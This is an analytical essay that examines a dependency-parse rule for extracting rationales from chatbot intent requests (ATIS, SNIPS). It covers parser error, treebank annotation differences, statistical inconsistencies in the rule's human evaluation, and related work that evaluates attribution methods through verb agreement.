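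Even careful annotators sometimes tag common and proper nouns inconsistently. In the hand-corrected tags of the Universal Dependencies ATIS treebank, "airline" is a proper noun 341 times and a common noun 194 times. Much of this variation is legitimate, since the word is often part of a company's name. But "Saturday" is a common noun 137 times and a proper noun five times. When "Saturday" is tagged as a common noun, step 5 would keep it in "which airlines fly to Boston on Saturday" and drop "Boston", although neither word affects the intent.

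### One wrong link changes the explanation

So far the parses have been correct, but an incorrect parse can change which words the rule marks. In "Book a table at the top-rated pub in Garner", the rule marks "book table pub" if the parser attaches "pub" to "book", but only "book table" if it attaches "pub" to "table". Omitting "pub" matters because it is the only word that shows this is a restaurant booking, since "table" could in principle mean furniture.

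A further error could produce a worse result. If the parser attaches "pub" to "table" and "Garner" to "book", "Garner" is the only oblique nominal and step 5 does not apply. Following the steps literally then gives "book table Garner", which omits the kind of place and includes the name of the town.

If the parser wrongly attaches "facility" to "find" in the request about an airline with a meal facility, the rule collects "facility" as an oblique nominal and then adds its compound, "meal". The output becomes "find airline meal facility", which is misleading because "meal" could easily suggest the label atis-meal.

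These two requests need opposite treatment. If the parser tends to attach such phrases to the verb, the rule will keep "pub" but also let in "meal facility". If it tends to attach them to the nearest noun, the rule will lose both. *Dependency Parsing for Spoken Dialog Systems* mentions earlier work showing that automatic conversion of older treebanks has particular trouble with nominal modifiers and oblique nominals, and the rule relies most on the distinction between these two.

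### How accurate are parsers on spoken requests?

Researchers usually report two scores for a parser. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words that the parser attaches to the right head, which is the word each one depends on. The labelled attachment score counts a word only if its relation to the head is also correct. The labelled score is more relevant to the rule because the rule treats a direct object differently from a nominal modifier.

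The explanation "book table pub" requires three correct links: "book" as the root, "table" as its object and "pub" as its oblique nominal. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right in only 73% of cases:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a parser that misreads one part of a sentence often misreads the rest. All three links would be right in 90% of cases if errors always occurred together, and in 70% if they never did.

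Parsers have scored below 90% on speech to chatbots. *Dependency Parsing for Spoken Dialog Systems* introduced ConvBank, a treebank of 1,500 utterances that people spoke to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa platform, as transcribed by speech recognition software. A parser trained on web text had a labelled score of 65.9% on the 500 test utterances. Further training on the other 1,000 raised this to 77.8%. The treebank's two annotators agreed on 80.5% of labelled links, so some of the remaining errors may be in utterances that people also find unclear.

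Several of the errors in ConvBank would affect the rule. In "you know you my name", where the speaker starts again, the parser trained on web text parsed the second "you" as an indirect object. The speech recogniser also dropped words and cut off up to 5% of turns before the speaker had finished. Even the better parser made mistakes on titles such as "Top Gun" and "Kitchen Table Wisdom". This matters for SNIPS because many of its requests name a film, song or book, and a misparsed title can give the rule a false verb or object.

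ConvBank dates from 2019, and parsers have improved since. Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, tested several on conversations between children and adults. The sentences average about six words, similar to chatbot commands in length but not in content. Stanza, a widely used parser, reached a labelled score of 85.2% without special training, and the best parser trained on such conversations reached 92.5%. Stanza often mistook names used to address someone, such as "Thomas", for the root or the object when no comma set them apart. A user who begins a request with the assistant's name could cause the same error.

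Some parsers have been trained on the hand-made treebank for ATIS itself. ÚFAL's *UDPipe 2 Models*, a list of parsers from a Czech research institute, gives a labelled score of 94.5% when sentence and word boundaries are given, and 92.7% when the parser has to find them itself, which is hard in text without punctuation. Stanza's *Model Performance* gives 92.6% under the second condition. A chatbot usually receives one request at a time, so the 94.5% figure is probably closer to its situation.

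| Test sentences | Parser | Right head | Right head and relation | Three links all right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBank | trained on web text | 77.4% | 65.9% | 29% |
| ConvBank | also trained on ConvBank | 85.1% | 77.8% | 47% |
| Child–adult conversation | Stanza, no special training | 89.2% | 85.2% | 62% |
| Child–adult conversation | trained on such conversation | 94.9% | 92.5% | 79% |
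| ATIS | trained on ATIS | 96.1% | 94.5% | 84% |

The last column is only a rough guide. Some parsing errors, such as attaching "the" to the wrong noun, have no effect on the output. But these averages also include many easy links. Prepositions and determiners make up about 29% of the words in the ATIS treebank, and a parser that gets nearly all of them right can score high despite frequent errors on the links that the rule needs. None of the figures is for the CoreNLP parser that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya used.

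The best results require parse trees made by people. Two experienced annotators labeled ConvBank and a third reviewed their work, and the parser for child–adult conversation was trained on tens of thousands of manually corrected sentences. A rule that replaces human marking of rationales may therefore still need more highly trained people to correct parses, though the resulting treebank can serve many purposes.

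### Different parsers use different trees

A low score does not always mean a bad parser. In *We can still parse using syntactic rules*, Ghaly (2026) tested spaCy, a popular language-processing library, on the ATIS test sentences. SpaCy found the right head for only 40% of words, while Ghaly's parser, which uses 145 hand-written grammar rules, found it for 54%.

Much of spaCy's gap probably comes from its annotation scheme. Padovani and colleagues note that spaCy does not produce Universal Dependencies trees. In "fly from Boston", Universal Dependencies attaches "Boston" to "fly" and "from" to "Boston", whereas spaCy attaches "from" to "fly" and "Boston" to "from", so both words count as errors. Cesur, Kuzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Building Annotated Parallel Corpora Using the ATIS Dataset*, count 13,131 prepositions and similar markers among the 61,879 words of the English treebank,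 or 21%. If each of them also causes a noun to be counted as an error, this difference alone explains errors on up to 42% of all words, out of the 60% that spaCy got wrong.

The difference affects the nine steps as well as the scoring. SpaCy's English trees have no relation called *obl*, so steps 4 and 5 would find no oblique nominals. Unless the rule were rewritten for spaCy's output, it would miss "playlist" in "Add this item to a playlist."

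Scoring is also difficult when a sentence allows two good analyses, as with "pub". *Lost in Speech* (2026), a study of bilingual conversation, proposes a more lenient measure that scores words, heads and relations separately and gives relations the most weight. This is fairer to parsers, but it wouldn't show how often the rule's explanations change. Measuring that requires running the rule on two sets of trees and comparing the outputs.

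### Separating the parser's errors from the rule's

The ATIS treebank makes this comparison possible. Its 5,432 sentences come from the same recordings as the 5,871 ATIS requests that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya started from. A program assigned parts of speech, and three annotators with a background in linguistics corrected them and then drew all the dependency links by hand.

A researcher could separate parser errors from flaws in the rule by running the nine steps on both the hand-made trees and a parser's trees for the same sentences, then comparing the results with the words people mark as reasons for the label. If a marked word is missing only from the explanation based on the parser's tree, the parser caused the error. If it is missing from both explanations, as "aircraft" would be, the rule needs changing, and a better parser won't help. The same comparison works for superfluous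 words, such as "meal" in the request about an airline.

Occasionally a parsing error will cancel out an error in the rule. A parser that wrongly made "aircraft" the subject of "are" would lead the rule to a better explanation than the correct tree would. Counting only the final matches with human marks would hide this, and the rule's explanations could get worse with a more accurate parser.

The comparison needn't be expensive. The treebank's test set has 586 sentences, averaging about 11 words each. At the speed Joshi and colleagues measured for film reviews, adjusted for length, three people could mark all of them in a combined 32 hours or so, which would cost roughly $500 at $16 an hour. The test set is also the right part of the treebank to use because ATIS parsers are not trained on it.

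Even hand-made trees are open to dispute, however. Cesur and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 91% of heads in English but only 82% of heads and relations together. A parser trained on the finished treebank matches it more closely than the annotators matched each other, probably because it has learned the treebank's conventions. Some of these are unusual. In "List california airports", the treebank labels "california" a nominal modifier, though English treebanks usually label such a word a compound. The rule drops "california" under either label because it is a proper noun, but it would lose a common noun labelled a nominal modifier.

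### Other languages

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya tested only English and warn that the rule may work less well in other languages because their structures differ. The Turkish ATIS treebank would be a good test. Cesur and colleagues translated the same sentences using machine translation, and human translators corrected the results. Because the requests are the same, any difference in the rule's output would come from the language and its annotation.

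Some differences between English and Turkish should not cause problems. Turkish uses suffixes where English uses prepositions, so "to Denver" is "Denver'a" and "from Denver" is "Denver'dan", but the rule already deletes English prepositions as stop words. Word order doesn't matter either, because the steps follow the links of the tree.

The trouble is with nouns that modify other nouns. The rule keeps such a noun if it is a compound and drops it if it is a nominal modifier, and the two treebanks use these relations very differently, as the counts from Universal Dependencies show:

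| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal modifiers, as a share of all words | 14% | 25% |
| Common nouns that are nominal modifiers of a common noun | 861 | 2,796 |
| Common nouns that are compounds of a common noun | 1,755 | 553 |

The rule can keep compounds, which make up about two thirds of these links between common nouns in English but only about one in six in Turkish. The steps would run unchanged on Turkish trees and produce explanations that look normal, but they would drop many words whose English counterparts they keep.

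French poses a similar problem. "Meal options" is "options de repas" (literally "options of meal"), where "repas" would normally be a nominal modifier. The rule would reduce the request about meals to "options", which is useless as an explanation. In SUD, a scheme related to Universal Dependencies, the French annotations do not use the compound relation, so step 7 could never apply. To adapt the rule, someone who knows the language would have to decide which nominal modifiers to keep, which is difficult even in English, as the aircraft request shows.

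Parsers also tend to be less accurate in other languages. On Turkish ATIS, ÚFAL reports a labelled score of 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for English, even though both parsers were trained on translations of the same requests. If errors were independent, a parser would get three links all right 72% of the time in Turkish and 84% in English.

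## How that rule was checked against human judgement, and what the check shows

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya showed people only the words that the rule had extracted from a request and asked them to choose the intent. They also scored five kinds of neural network against the rule's explanations. The people did very well and the networks did badly, but neither result directly compares the rule with human marks, because the researchers did not ask anyone to mark the words that explain a request's label.

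### Guessing the intent from a few words

The three evaluators were two PhD candidates in linguistics and one person with a master's degree in English. They received short definitions of the intents with some examples, then picked the most suitable intent for extracts such as "watch television show". Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya drew an equal number of requests from every intent. They report selecting 200 samples "from both datasets", which could mean 200 from each or 200 altogether.

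Average accuracy was 96.3% on ATIS and 97.8% on SNIPS. Random guesses would be right about 5% of the time on ATIS, which has 21 intents to choose from, and 14% on SNIPS, which has seven. Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 on ATIS and 0.74 on SNIPS, and both values count as "substantial" agreement on a common scale.

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya conclude that the explanations are of high quality and attribute most of the errors to intents that overlap in meaning. On ATIS, evaluators mostly confused atis-flight with atis-airline or atis-flight-time, for example in the extract "show Lufthansa flights". On SNIPS, evaluators had trouble with SearchCreativeWork, which covers requests to find films, songs and other works. The rule reduced "Find me the song called The Budapest Beacon" to "Find song", and all three evaluators chose PlayMusic. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya suggest that even the full request may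 not be enough to identify the right intent in such cases.

That may be true of some requests, but nobody in the check read the full text. If people who read the whole request about The Budapest Beacon also chose PlayMusic, the label would be at fault. If they chose SearchCreativeWork, the rule would have removed words they needed, probably "called" and the title.

### The accuracy and agreement figures do not fit together

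Two evaluators can disagree about an extract only if at least one of them is wrong. On ATIS the average error rate was 3.7%, so two evaluators would disagree on at most 7.4% of extracts and agree on at least 92.6%. Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

With 21 equally common intents, Pₑ is about 1/21, or 0.048. Kappa should then be at least (0.926 − 0.048) / 0.952, or 0.92, but the published figure is 0.67. The same calculation for SNIPS gives at least 0.95, compared with a published 0.74.

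Unequal classes would raise chance agreement and lower kappa. *Continuous representations of intents for dialogue systems* (Jacobsen and Ragni, 2021) puts the share of flight requests in ATIS at about 70%. Even if the sample had been that uneven, chance agreement would be about 0.5 and kappa would still be at least 0.85. The classes in SNIPS are balanced.

Majority voting might explain the gap. If an extract counted as correct whenever at least two of the three evaluators chose the right intent, accuracy could be high even if the evaluators often disagreed. In that case, the published kappas imply that individual evaluators were right at most 84% of the time on ATIS and 89% on SNIPS. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya do not say whether they used a majority vote.

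The exact percentages make it less likely that the accuracies come from majority votes. A majority vote on 200 requests can give 96.0% or 96.5%, but not 96.3%. The samples may not have had exactly 200 requests, since 200 does not divide evenly by 21 or seven, but no sample of between 187 and 222 requests would give 97.8% by majority vote. Individual judgements fit much better. Three evaluators judging 200 requests per dataset make 600 judgements, and 578 correct ones would give 96.3%, while 587 would give 97.8%. This also suggests that each sample had 200 requests. The accuracies therefore look like averages over individual judgements, in which case the kappas are wrong or measure something else.

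It is unclear whether a typical evaluator was wrong about one ATIS extract in 27 or one in six. In either case, people identified the intent far more often than expected by chance.

The accuracy on ATIS as a whole could also be quite different, because every intent counted equally in the sample. If the 200 requests were spread evenly over 21 intents, only nine or ten were about flights, even though flight requests make up most of the dataset and that intent appears in both of the pairs that evaluators confused most. If 10 of the 22 errors were on flight requests, evaluators would have been wrong in about a third of their judgements on flights, and accuracy on a sample with the natural mix of intents would be only about 75%. The number of errors on flights is unknown, so this example only illustrates how much the overall accuracy depends on a few requests.

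### What a correct guess can show

The test measures whether the extracted words are sufficient for a person to choose the label, and it can expose some bad explanations. For example, the published steps extract "airport types" from the aircraft request, and a person who saw only those words would probably choose atis-airport.

However, the test does not show that people would mark the same words as the rule. Evaluators could probably identify atis-flight from "flights", "show flights" or "flights Philadelphia Denver", so all three extracts would score equally well. Yet a model that relied on "flights" alone would lose points if the reference were "show flights". Many ATIS intents, such as atis-meal and atis-airline, are also named after the word that identifies them, so one matching word is often enough for a correct guess, whatever else the rule has marked.

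An accuracy of 96% is hard to judge without knowing how well people do with other selections of words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced a classifier that sees only an extracted part of each text, includes such comparisons. Three Mechanical Turk workers classified each of 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and each of 100 answers to reading comprehension questions as true or false. They saw only the selected words, and the majority vote decided each label.

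| Words shown | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| Chosen by the new method, one unbroken run | 92% | 69% |
| Chosen by the new method, scattered | 87% | 65% |
| Chosen at random, one unbroken run | 84% | 65% |
| Chosen at random, scattered | 65% | 58% |

An accuracy of 92% on film reviews is only 8 points above the 84% that a random passage gives. For reading comprehension, the comparison with human marks is as useful as that random baseline, because 69% might otherwise seem a reasonable score for a hard task.

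Random words would do worse on chatbot requests, which have more possible labels and fewer words that repeat the same evidence. But on average the rule keeps more than a third of each request, so a random selection of that size would often include the key word. In the ten-word request about Lufthansa, four random words would include "flights" 40% of the time.

A more demanding comparison would delete only the stop words, turning the Lufthansa request into "show Lufthansa flights Philadelphia Denver". This needs no parser and might work better than the rule's output, since a departure city and a destination suggest that the user wants a flight rather than an airline. If people guessed as well from all the content words as from the rule's output, the label-guessing test would not support using a parse tree.

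Comparing answers based on extracts with answers based on the full text shows how much information the missing words carried. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *PALRACE* with 800 multiple-choice questions about English passages. Participants marked at most five words in each passage as relevant to the question. At least a week later, they answered the questions from marked words alone, with every letter of the other words replaced by "z". Another group answered from the whole passage.

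On questions about facts, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 79.0% with the marked words and 78.7% with the whole passage. On questions about the purpose of a passage, accuracy was 65.0% with the marked words and 78.8% with the whole passage, so difficult questions alone don't explain the low score. The loss may be larger than these figures suggest, because participants had marked half of the passages themselves and could have remembered them. The same comparison on SNIPS and ATIS would show whether intents such as SearchCreativeWork are unclear in themselves.

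Guessing from extracts also can't show whether the rule left out other good evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the reverse test, in which people see a text with the explanation removed and guess its sentiment. If the explanation contained all the evidence, they should be right only about half the time. Removing the explanation from "Where can I watch the television show The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?" would leave "Where can I the The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?", which still looks like a question about a film or book. The title would count as evidence that the rule missed, although the rule is meant to leave such names out.

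### How models scored against the rule

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya trained the networks BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, an LSTM and a CNN on both datasets. They compared the five highest-scoring words in each request with the rule's output. They then trained each model again with an extra penalty for disagreeing with the rule:

Loss = classification error + λ × Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of word i by integrated gradients, tᵢ is 1 if the rule marks the word and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The results for BERT and GPT-2 without and with the penalty were:

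| | BERT, ATIS | GPT-2, ATIS | BERT, SNIPS | GPT-2, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% → 97.6% | 88.5% → 91.6% | 98.3% → 98.4% | 98.4% → 98.5% |
| Token F1 | 0.315 → 0.346 | 0.234 → 0.267 | 0.412 → 0.432 | 0.402 → 0.433 |
| IOU F1 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
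| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.003 → −0.06 | 0.008 → 0.004 | 0.007 → 0.001 |

From results like these, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya conclude that models can classify well without explaining well. But across models, higher accuracy goes with higher Token F1. On ATIS without the penalty, the CNN has the lowest accuracy and Token F1, and RoBERTa has the highest of both. The conclusion therefore depends on the Token F1 scores being low in absolute terms, which depends heavily on how they were calculated.

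### Why five words are too many

If an explanation always has five words and the reference has n words, with n no greater than five, the highest possible Token F1 is 2n / (n + 5). The IOU threshold is even harder to pass. The table below treats each explanation as a single set of words.

| Words in the reference | Highest possible Token F1 | Reference words needed to pass the IOU threshold |
|---|---|---|
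| 1 | 0.33 | cannot pass |
| 2 | 0.57 | cannot pass |
| 3 | 0.75 | all 3 |
| 4 | 0.89 | all 4 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |

A two-word reference such as "find song" or "show flights" can never count as a match, because the overlap is at most 2/5. With four reference words, a model that finds three of them has an overlap of exactly 0.5 and still fails. The low IOU scores are therefore weak evidence that the models use the wrong words.

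The highest possible Token F1 is about 0.81 for the average SNIPS reference of 3.4 words and about 0.91 for the ATIS average of 4.2 words. Variation in reference length lowers these limits a little further. DeYoung and colleagues avoid much of this problem when they test faithfulness by setting the number of words to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. The equivalent here would be three words for SNIPS and four for ATIS.

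But the ceiling can't explain scores as low as 0.315. They are lower than one would expect from picking words at random. *Joint Intent Detection And Slot Filling Based on Continual Learning Model* (2021) gives average request lengths of 11.28 words for ATIS and 9.05 for SNIPS. Five random words from a request of L words should include about 5n/L of the n reference words. That leads to the following rough estimates:

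| Explanation | Token F1 on ATIS | Token F1 on SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every word in the request | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Five random words | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| BERT, trained without the rule's marks | 0.315 | 0.412 |
| Best model trained with them | 0.354 | 0.433 |

These estimates use averages, so they could be off by a few hundredths, but the ATIS gap is too large for that to matter much. Five random content words would do even better, since the rule never keeps stop words.

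Scores below chance have been reported before. On the commonsense questions in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME agreed with human marks slightly less well than a random ranking of the words. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.544 for LIME and 0.594 for the random ranking. Attribution methods may favour words that the rule excludes. Kamp and colleagues found that integrated gradients often picks stop words in sentence pairs, and Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya observe that models on SNIPS focus on the names of films and actors.

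There may also be a technical cause. BERT splits rare words into pieces and adds special markers to each input. The CNN and LSTM took inputs of a fixed length of 80, so shorter requests must have been padded with empty positions. If any of these pieces, markers or empty positions ranked among the top five, the explanation would contain fewer than five real words. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya do not describe how they handled this.

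The main predicate was among the top five words in 70–80% of requests, whereas random selection would include it about 44% of the time on ATIS and 55% on SNIPS, so the models made some use of the grammar that the rule relies on. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from the other words in the reference. The rule may have been wrong to mark some of them, but this can't be checked without human marks.

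The two faithfulness metrics also need to be compared with a random baseline. Five words are more than half of an average SNIPS request, so removing any five would probably lower the model's confidence considerably. A comprehensiveness of 0.68 is impressive only if random deletions give a much lower figure.

### Training and scoring on the same rule

Training with the penalty raised Token F1, which Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya regard as a sign of more human-like reasoning. But the same rule supplies both the training target and the reference, so a model that learned from it to prefer "airport" to "aircraft" would score higher. The gain shows that models can learn the rule's choices and apply them to new requests. The label-guessing check did not settle whether those choices are human-like.

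The gain is also small. On ATIS, BERT's improvement of 0.031 is roughly one more matching word in every seven requests. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya describe the gain as 3–4% on both datasets, but on SNIPS, with integrated gradients, it ranges from 0.002 for the LSTM to 0.031 for GPT-2.

Part of the problem may be the penalty. In the published formula, aᵢ is the average of a word's attributions across all labels. If these are attributions for the labels' probabilities, the average is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and a word that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The penalty would then be constant and have no effect on training.

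The average can be nonzero if the attributions are for the raw scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. But adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model could satisfy the penalty without changing how it distinguishes intents. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent both problems. The formula does not include this step, though the program may.

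The LIME results suggest that the training had some real effect. LIME uses only the model's predictions and played no part in the penalty. When Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya extracted explanations with it, BERT's Token F1 on ATIS was 0.26 before the training and 0.298 after. The reference explanations still make this comparison circular, but the rise makes it less likely that the training changed only the gradients.

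Accuracy is a better test, because the correct intents do not come from the rule. On ATIS, it rose by 3.9 percentage points for the CNN, 3.1 for GPT-2 and 2.0 for the LSTM. BERT gained only 0.4 points, or about four of the 893 test requests. On SNIPS, BERT's gain of 0.07 points is half a request out of 700, which is possible only if the figure is an average over several runs or test sets.

Even the larger gains may have little to do with the rule's choice of words. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya tried values of λ between 1 and 10¹⁰ and kept those with the best results, which gave the models with the penalty more chances to do well. They do not say whether they judged the results on separate data. They also did not train a model to focus on random words or on all content words. An extra penalty with poor targets can still help a small model by making the training data harder to memorise.

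They also report better predictions for rare intents, such as atis-meal. But the test set contains only six requests about meals, and BERT found two of them before the extra training. They give class-by-class results only for BERT without the penalty, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Comprehensiveness, which also does not depend on the rule's output, mostly got worse. With integrated gradients, it fell in eight of the ten comparisons, including all five on SNIPS. BERT's explanations on ATIS, for example, became more like the rule's but contained slightly less of what the model needed. A more favourable reading is that the model had learned to use more of the request and coped better when some words were missing. Sufficiency improved in nine of the ten comparisons, so the faithfulness results are mixed overall.

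Other researchers seem to have made little use of the dataset so far. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) briefly mentions the rule among earlier ways of guiding models, but its experiments use three other sets of chatbot requests. Its training targets come from attribution methods, including a new one that gives a language model the full list of intents and measures how deleting words changes the model's prediction.

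With these targets, comprehensiveness on Banking77, a set of banking requests with 77 intents, rose from 56.7% to 68.0% using the new method and to 61.8% using integrated gradients. These figures are shares of the model's original confidence, so they can't be compared directly with those for ATIS and SNIPS. But they show that guiding a model towards certain words doesn't have to make its explanations less comprehensive.

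*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* also tested models on requests that had been altered with keywords from a different intent. Accuracy on Banking77 was 70.3% for a model trained without guidance and 78.2% for one trained with the new method. That comparison is partly circular too, because the new method had selected the keywords. Integrated gradients had no part in selecting them, however, and training on its scores still raised accuracy to 77.9%. That result is stronger evidence that training changed what the model relies on than a higher Token F1 against the training target would be.

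The paper also warns that explanations can strengthen a model's confusion when similar intents share keywords. A model that learns to associate "set" and "alarm" with requests to set an alarm may give the same label to a request to check one. The dependency rule should handle this case well, because it would normally mark "check" as the main predicate. It is less helpful when different intents share a verb. "Show" could introduce an ATIS request for flights, fares or airlines, and the rule directs as much of the model's attention to that verb as to the noun that distinguishes the requests.

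## Grammatical agreement: reference explanations taken from syntax

People can reasonably disagree about whether "show" helps explain why a request is about flights, but grammar leaves less room for disagreement. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb ends in "-s" because its subject, "link", is singular. Changing "link" to "links" would change the verb to "encourage", whereas changing "editor" to "editors" would not affect the verb.

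This makes agreement the strongest case for taking reference explanations from a rule. Marking "link" does not depend on anyone's opinion about which words matter, and the label needs no annotator because the writer has already chosen the verb form. The rule can still give the wrong explanation if the parser picks the wrong subject. It also assumes that a model which predicts the right verb form has used the subject to do so. Grammar explains why "encourages" is correct, but a model could predict it in another way, such as by copying the number of the nearest noun.

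### Does the highest score fall on the subject?

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used agreement to compare attribution methods. They trained four small recurrent networks, which read text word by word, on Wikipedia sentences cut off just before a verb. The networks had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The sentences came from earlier work by Tal Linzen and colleagues, who had annotated them automatically.

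The test considers only the word with the highest attribution score, and it has two criteria:

- The subject criterion requires this word to be the subject of the verb. Poerner and colleagues apply it only when the network has predicted the right number.
- The number criterion requires a noun with the number that the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right.

If a network predicts a singular verb after "the link provided by the editor above", "link" meets both criteria because it is the subject and is singular, while "editor" meets only the number criterion. In "few if any events in history are", one method gave the highest score to "history", which meets neither criterion because it is singular and isn't the subject. The number criterion is useful mainly for wrong predictions. If a network predicts a plural verb for a singular subject, the subject can't explain the mistake,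 but a plural noun elsewhere in the sentence might.

Two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, did best overall. LRP divides the network's output backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs of each neuron in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the network's output and its output for a baseline input. Both methods pointed to the subject in 85–91% of correct predictions, depending on the network, compared with 27% for a word chosen at random.

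The random figure makes the test look harder than it is. The subject often stands right before the verb, and always choosing the last word would give 66–67%. On one network, LRP scored 90% and the last word 66%. Even if LRP got every one of the easy sentences right, it must have found the subject in 71% of the others:

(0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.71

The rule's main advantage is scale. Poerner and colleagues tested each method on about 1.4 million correct predictions. Even at ten seconds per sentence, one person would need almost 3,900 hours to mark the subjects by hand.

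The networks also made about 20,000 wrong predictions. In these cases, LRP and DeepLIFT pointed to a noun with the predicted number only 52–63% of the time, compared with 12–13% for a random word. In the remaining cases, either the methods failed or something other than a noun caused the wrong prediction. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors by the program that tagged the verbs as singular or plural. The networks were wrong about only 1.4% of the verbs, so tagging errors could account for a noticeable share of the mistakes.

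Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the subject is not always the only clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", "few" also shows that the verb will be plural. They conclude that the absolute scores are unreliable but that comparisons between methods remain valid. The comparisons are valid only if the rule's flaws affect all methods about equally. A method that correctly reported a network's reliance on "few" would score lower than one that preferred nouns.

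### Comparison with words that people marked

Poerner and colleagues designed another automatic test for tasks that usually require only a few words in one place, such as identifying the topic of a message. They split newsgroup messages into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents. The network then assigned a topic to each hybrid. An explanation passed if its top word came from a message on that topic. They did the same with positive and negative Yelp reviews.

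This reference requires no parser, but it is coarse. Any word from the right message counts as correct, even "the", and a positive review can contain negative sentences.

There was also a small human-marked benchmark of 188 newsgroup messages about medicine or electronics. For each message, a person had listed the relevant words. The table below shows how often each method's top word matched each reference, averaged over the four recurrent networks. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with an empty placeholder and measures how much the output changes. LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that feeds the network short runs of one to six words from the text.

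| | Hybrid newsgroup documents | Words people marked | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.67 |

On newsgroup messages, the automatic reference and the human marks produce similar rankings of explanation methods. Poerner and colleagues tested 19 methods on all five of their newsgroup networks, one of them convolutional. The four methods with the highest average scores are the same against both references, as are the four with the lowest. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.84. A researcher who only wanted to pick a good method could have done so without the human marks.

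The methods rank very differently on agreement than on newsgroup messages. LIMSSE does best on newsgroup messages but slightly worse than the last-word baseline on agreement. Its short samples often leave out either the subject or the words that connect it to the verb, so it highlights any noun with the right number. Occlusion works well when a single word decides the answer, but less well on long messages, which usually contain several words about their topic, so hiding one of them changes little.

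These results show that a reference for one task can be a poor guide to another, whether people or linguistic rules produced it. They are not evidence that the grammatical reference disagrees with people, because nobody marked the agreement sentences by hand.

Poerner and colleagues also doubt that human annotations are the right standard. In one benchmark message, a sender named Joel Kolstad asks whether radio frequencies can measure distance. LRP marked "Kolstad" as evidence for the topic of electronics, but the annotator did not. Of the name's 13 occurrences in the collection, 11 are in electronics messages, so a network could well have learned to associate it with the topic. If it did, LRP was right about the network but was marked wrong. The hybrid test would have counted "Kolstad" as correct because it came from an electronics message.

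A grammatical reference has the same weakness in principle. A network could have learned that a certain word in Wikipedia tends to come before plural verbs, and an explanation that revealed this would count as a mistake under the rule.

### When the model predicts the wrong verb

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) adapted the test to large language models, which predict the next word of a text. It divided the nouns before the verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular, so "consultant" is a cue and "parents" is an attractor.

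If the model predicts a singular verb, an explanation passes when the highest-scoring cue scores higher than every attractor. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, the reference is reversed, and "parents" must score higher than "consultant". A fixed reference would penalise an explanation that correctly identified the source of a mistake. However, grammar justifies the reference only for correct predictions. It doesn't explain why a model makes a mistake, and the reversed reference assumes that a noun with the wrong number is the cause.

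Language models pose a further difficulty because they choose from a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Ding and Koehn give the example "At the polling station people", after which a model might predict "vote". The plural noun "people" determines the verb's number, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". An explanation of "vote" could reasonably point to either.

Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's final layer, which chooses the word, with one trained only to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. They left the rest of the model unchanged. Attribution scores for this new output should reflect only what matters for number, so "polling station" no longer gets credit for helping to predict the verb's meaning.

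The disadvantage is that the scores now explain a slightly different model, because the new layer may use information that the original final layer ignored. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) illustrates this risk with small networks in which information about sentence structure was present but not necessary for the prediction.

For sentences from real text, Ding and Koehn used the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences. They kept only sentences with at least one attractor and excluded those in which the subject comes right before the verb or all the attractors come long before the subject. The filtering left 1,448 test cases from 49,168 sentences, but it avoided the many easy cases in the Wikipedia test.

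The table shows the share of cases that passed. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input 30 times and averages the resulting gradients.

| | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.575 | 0.842 |
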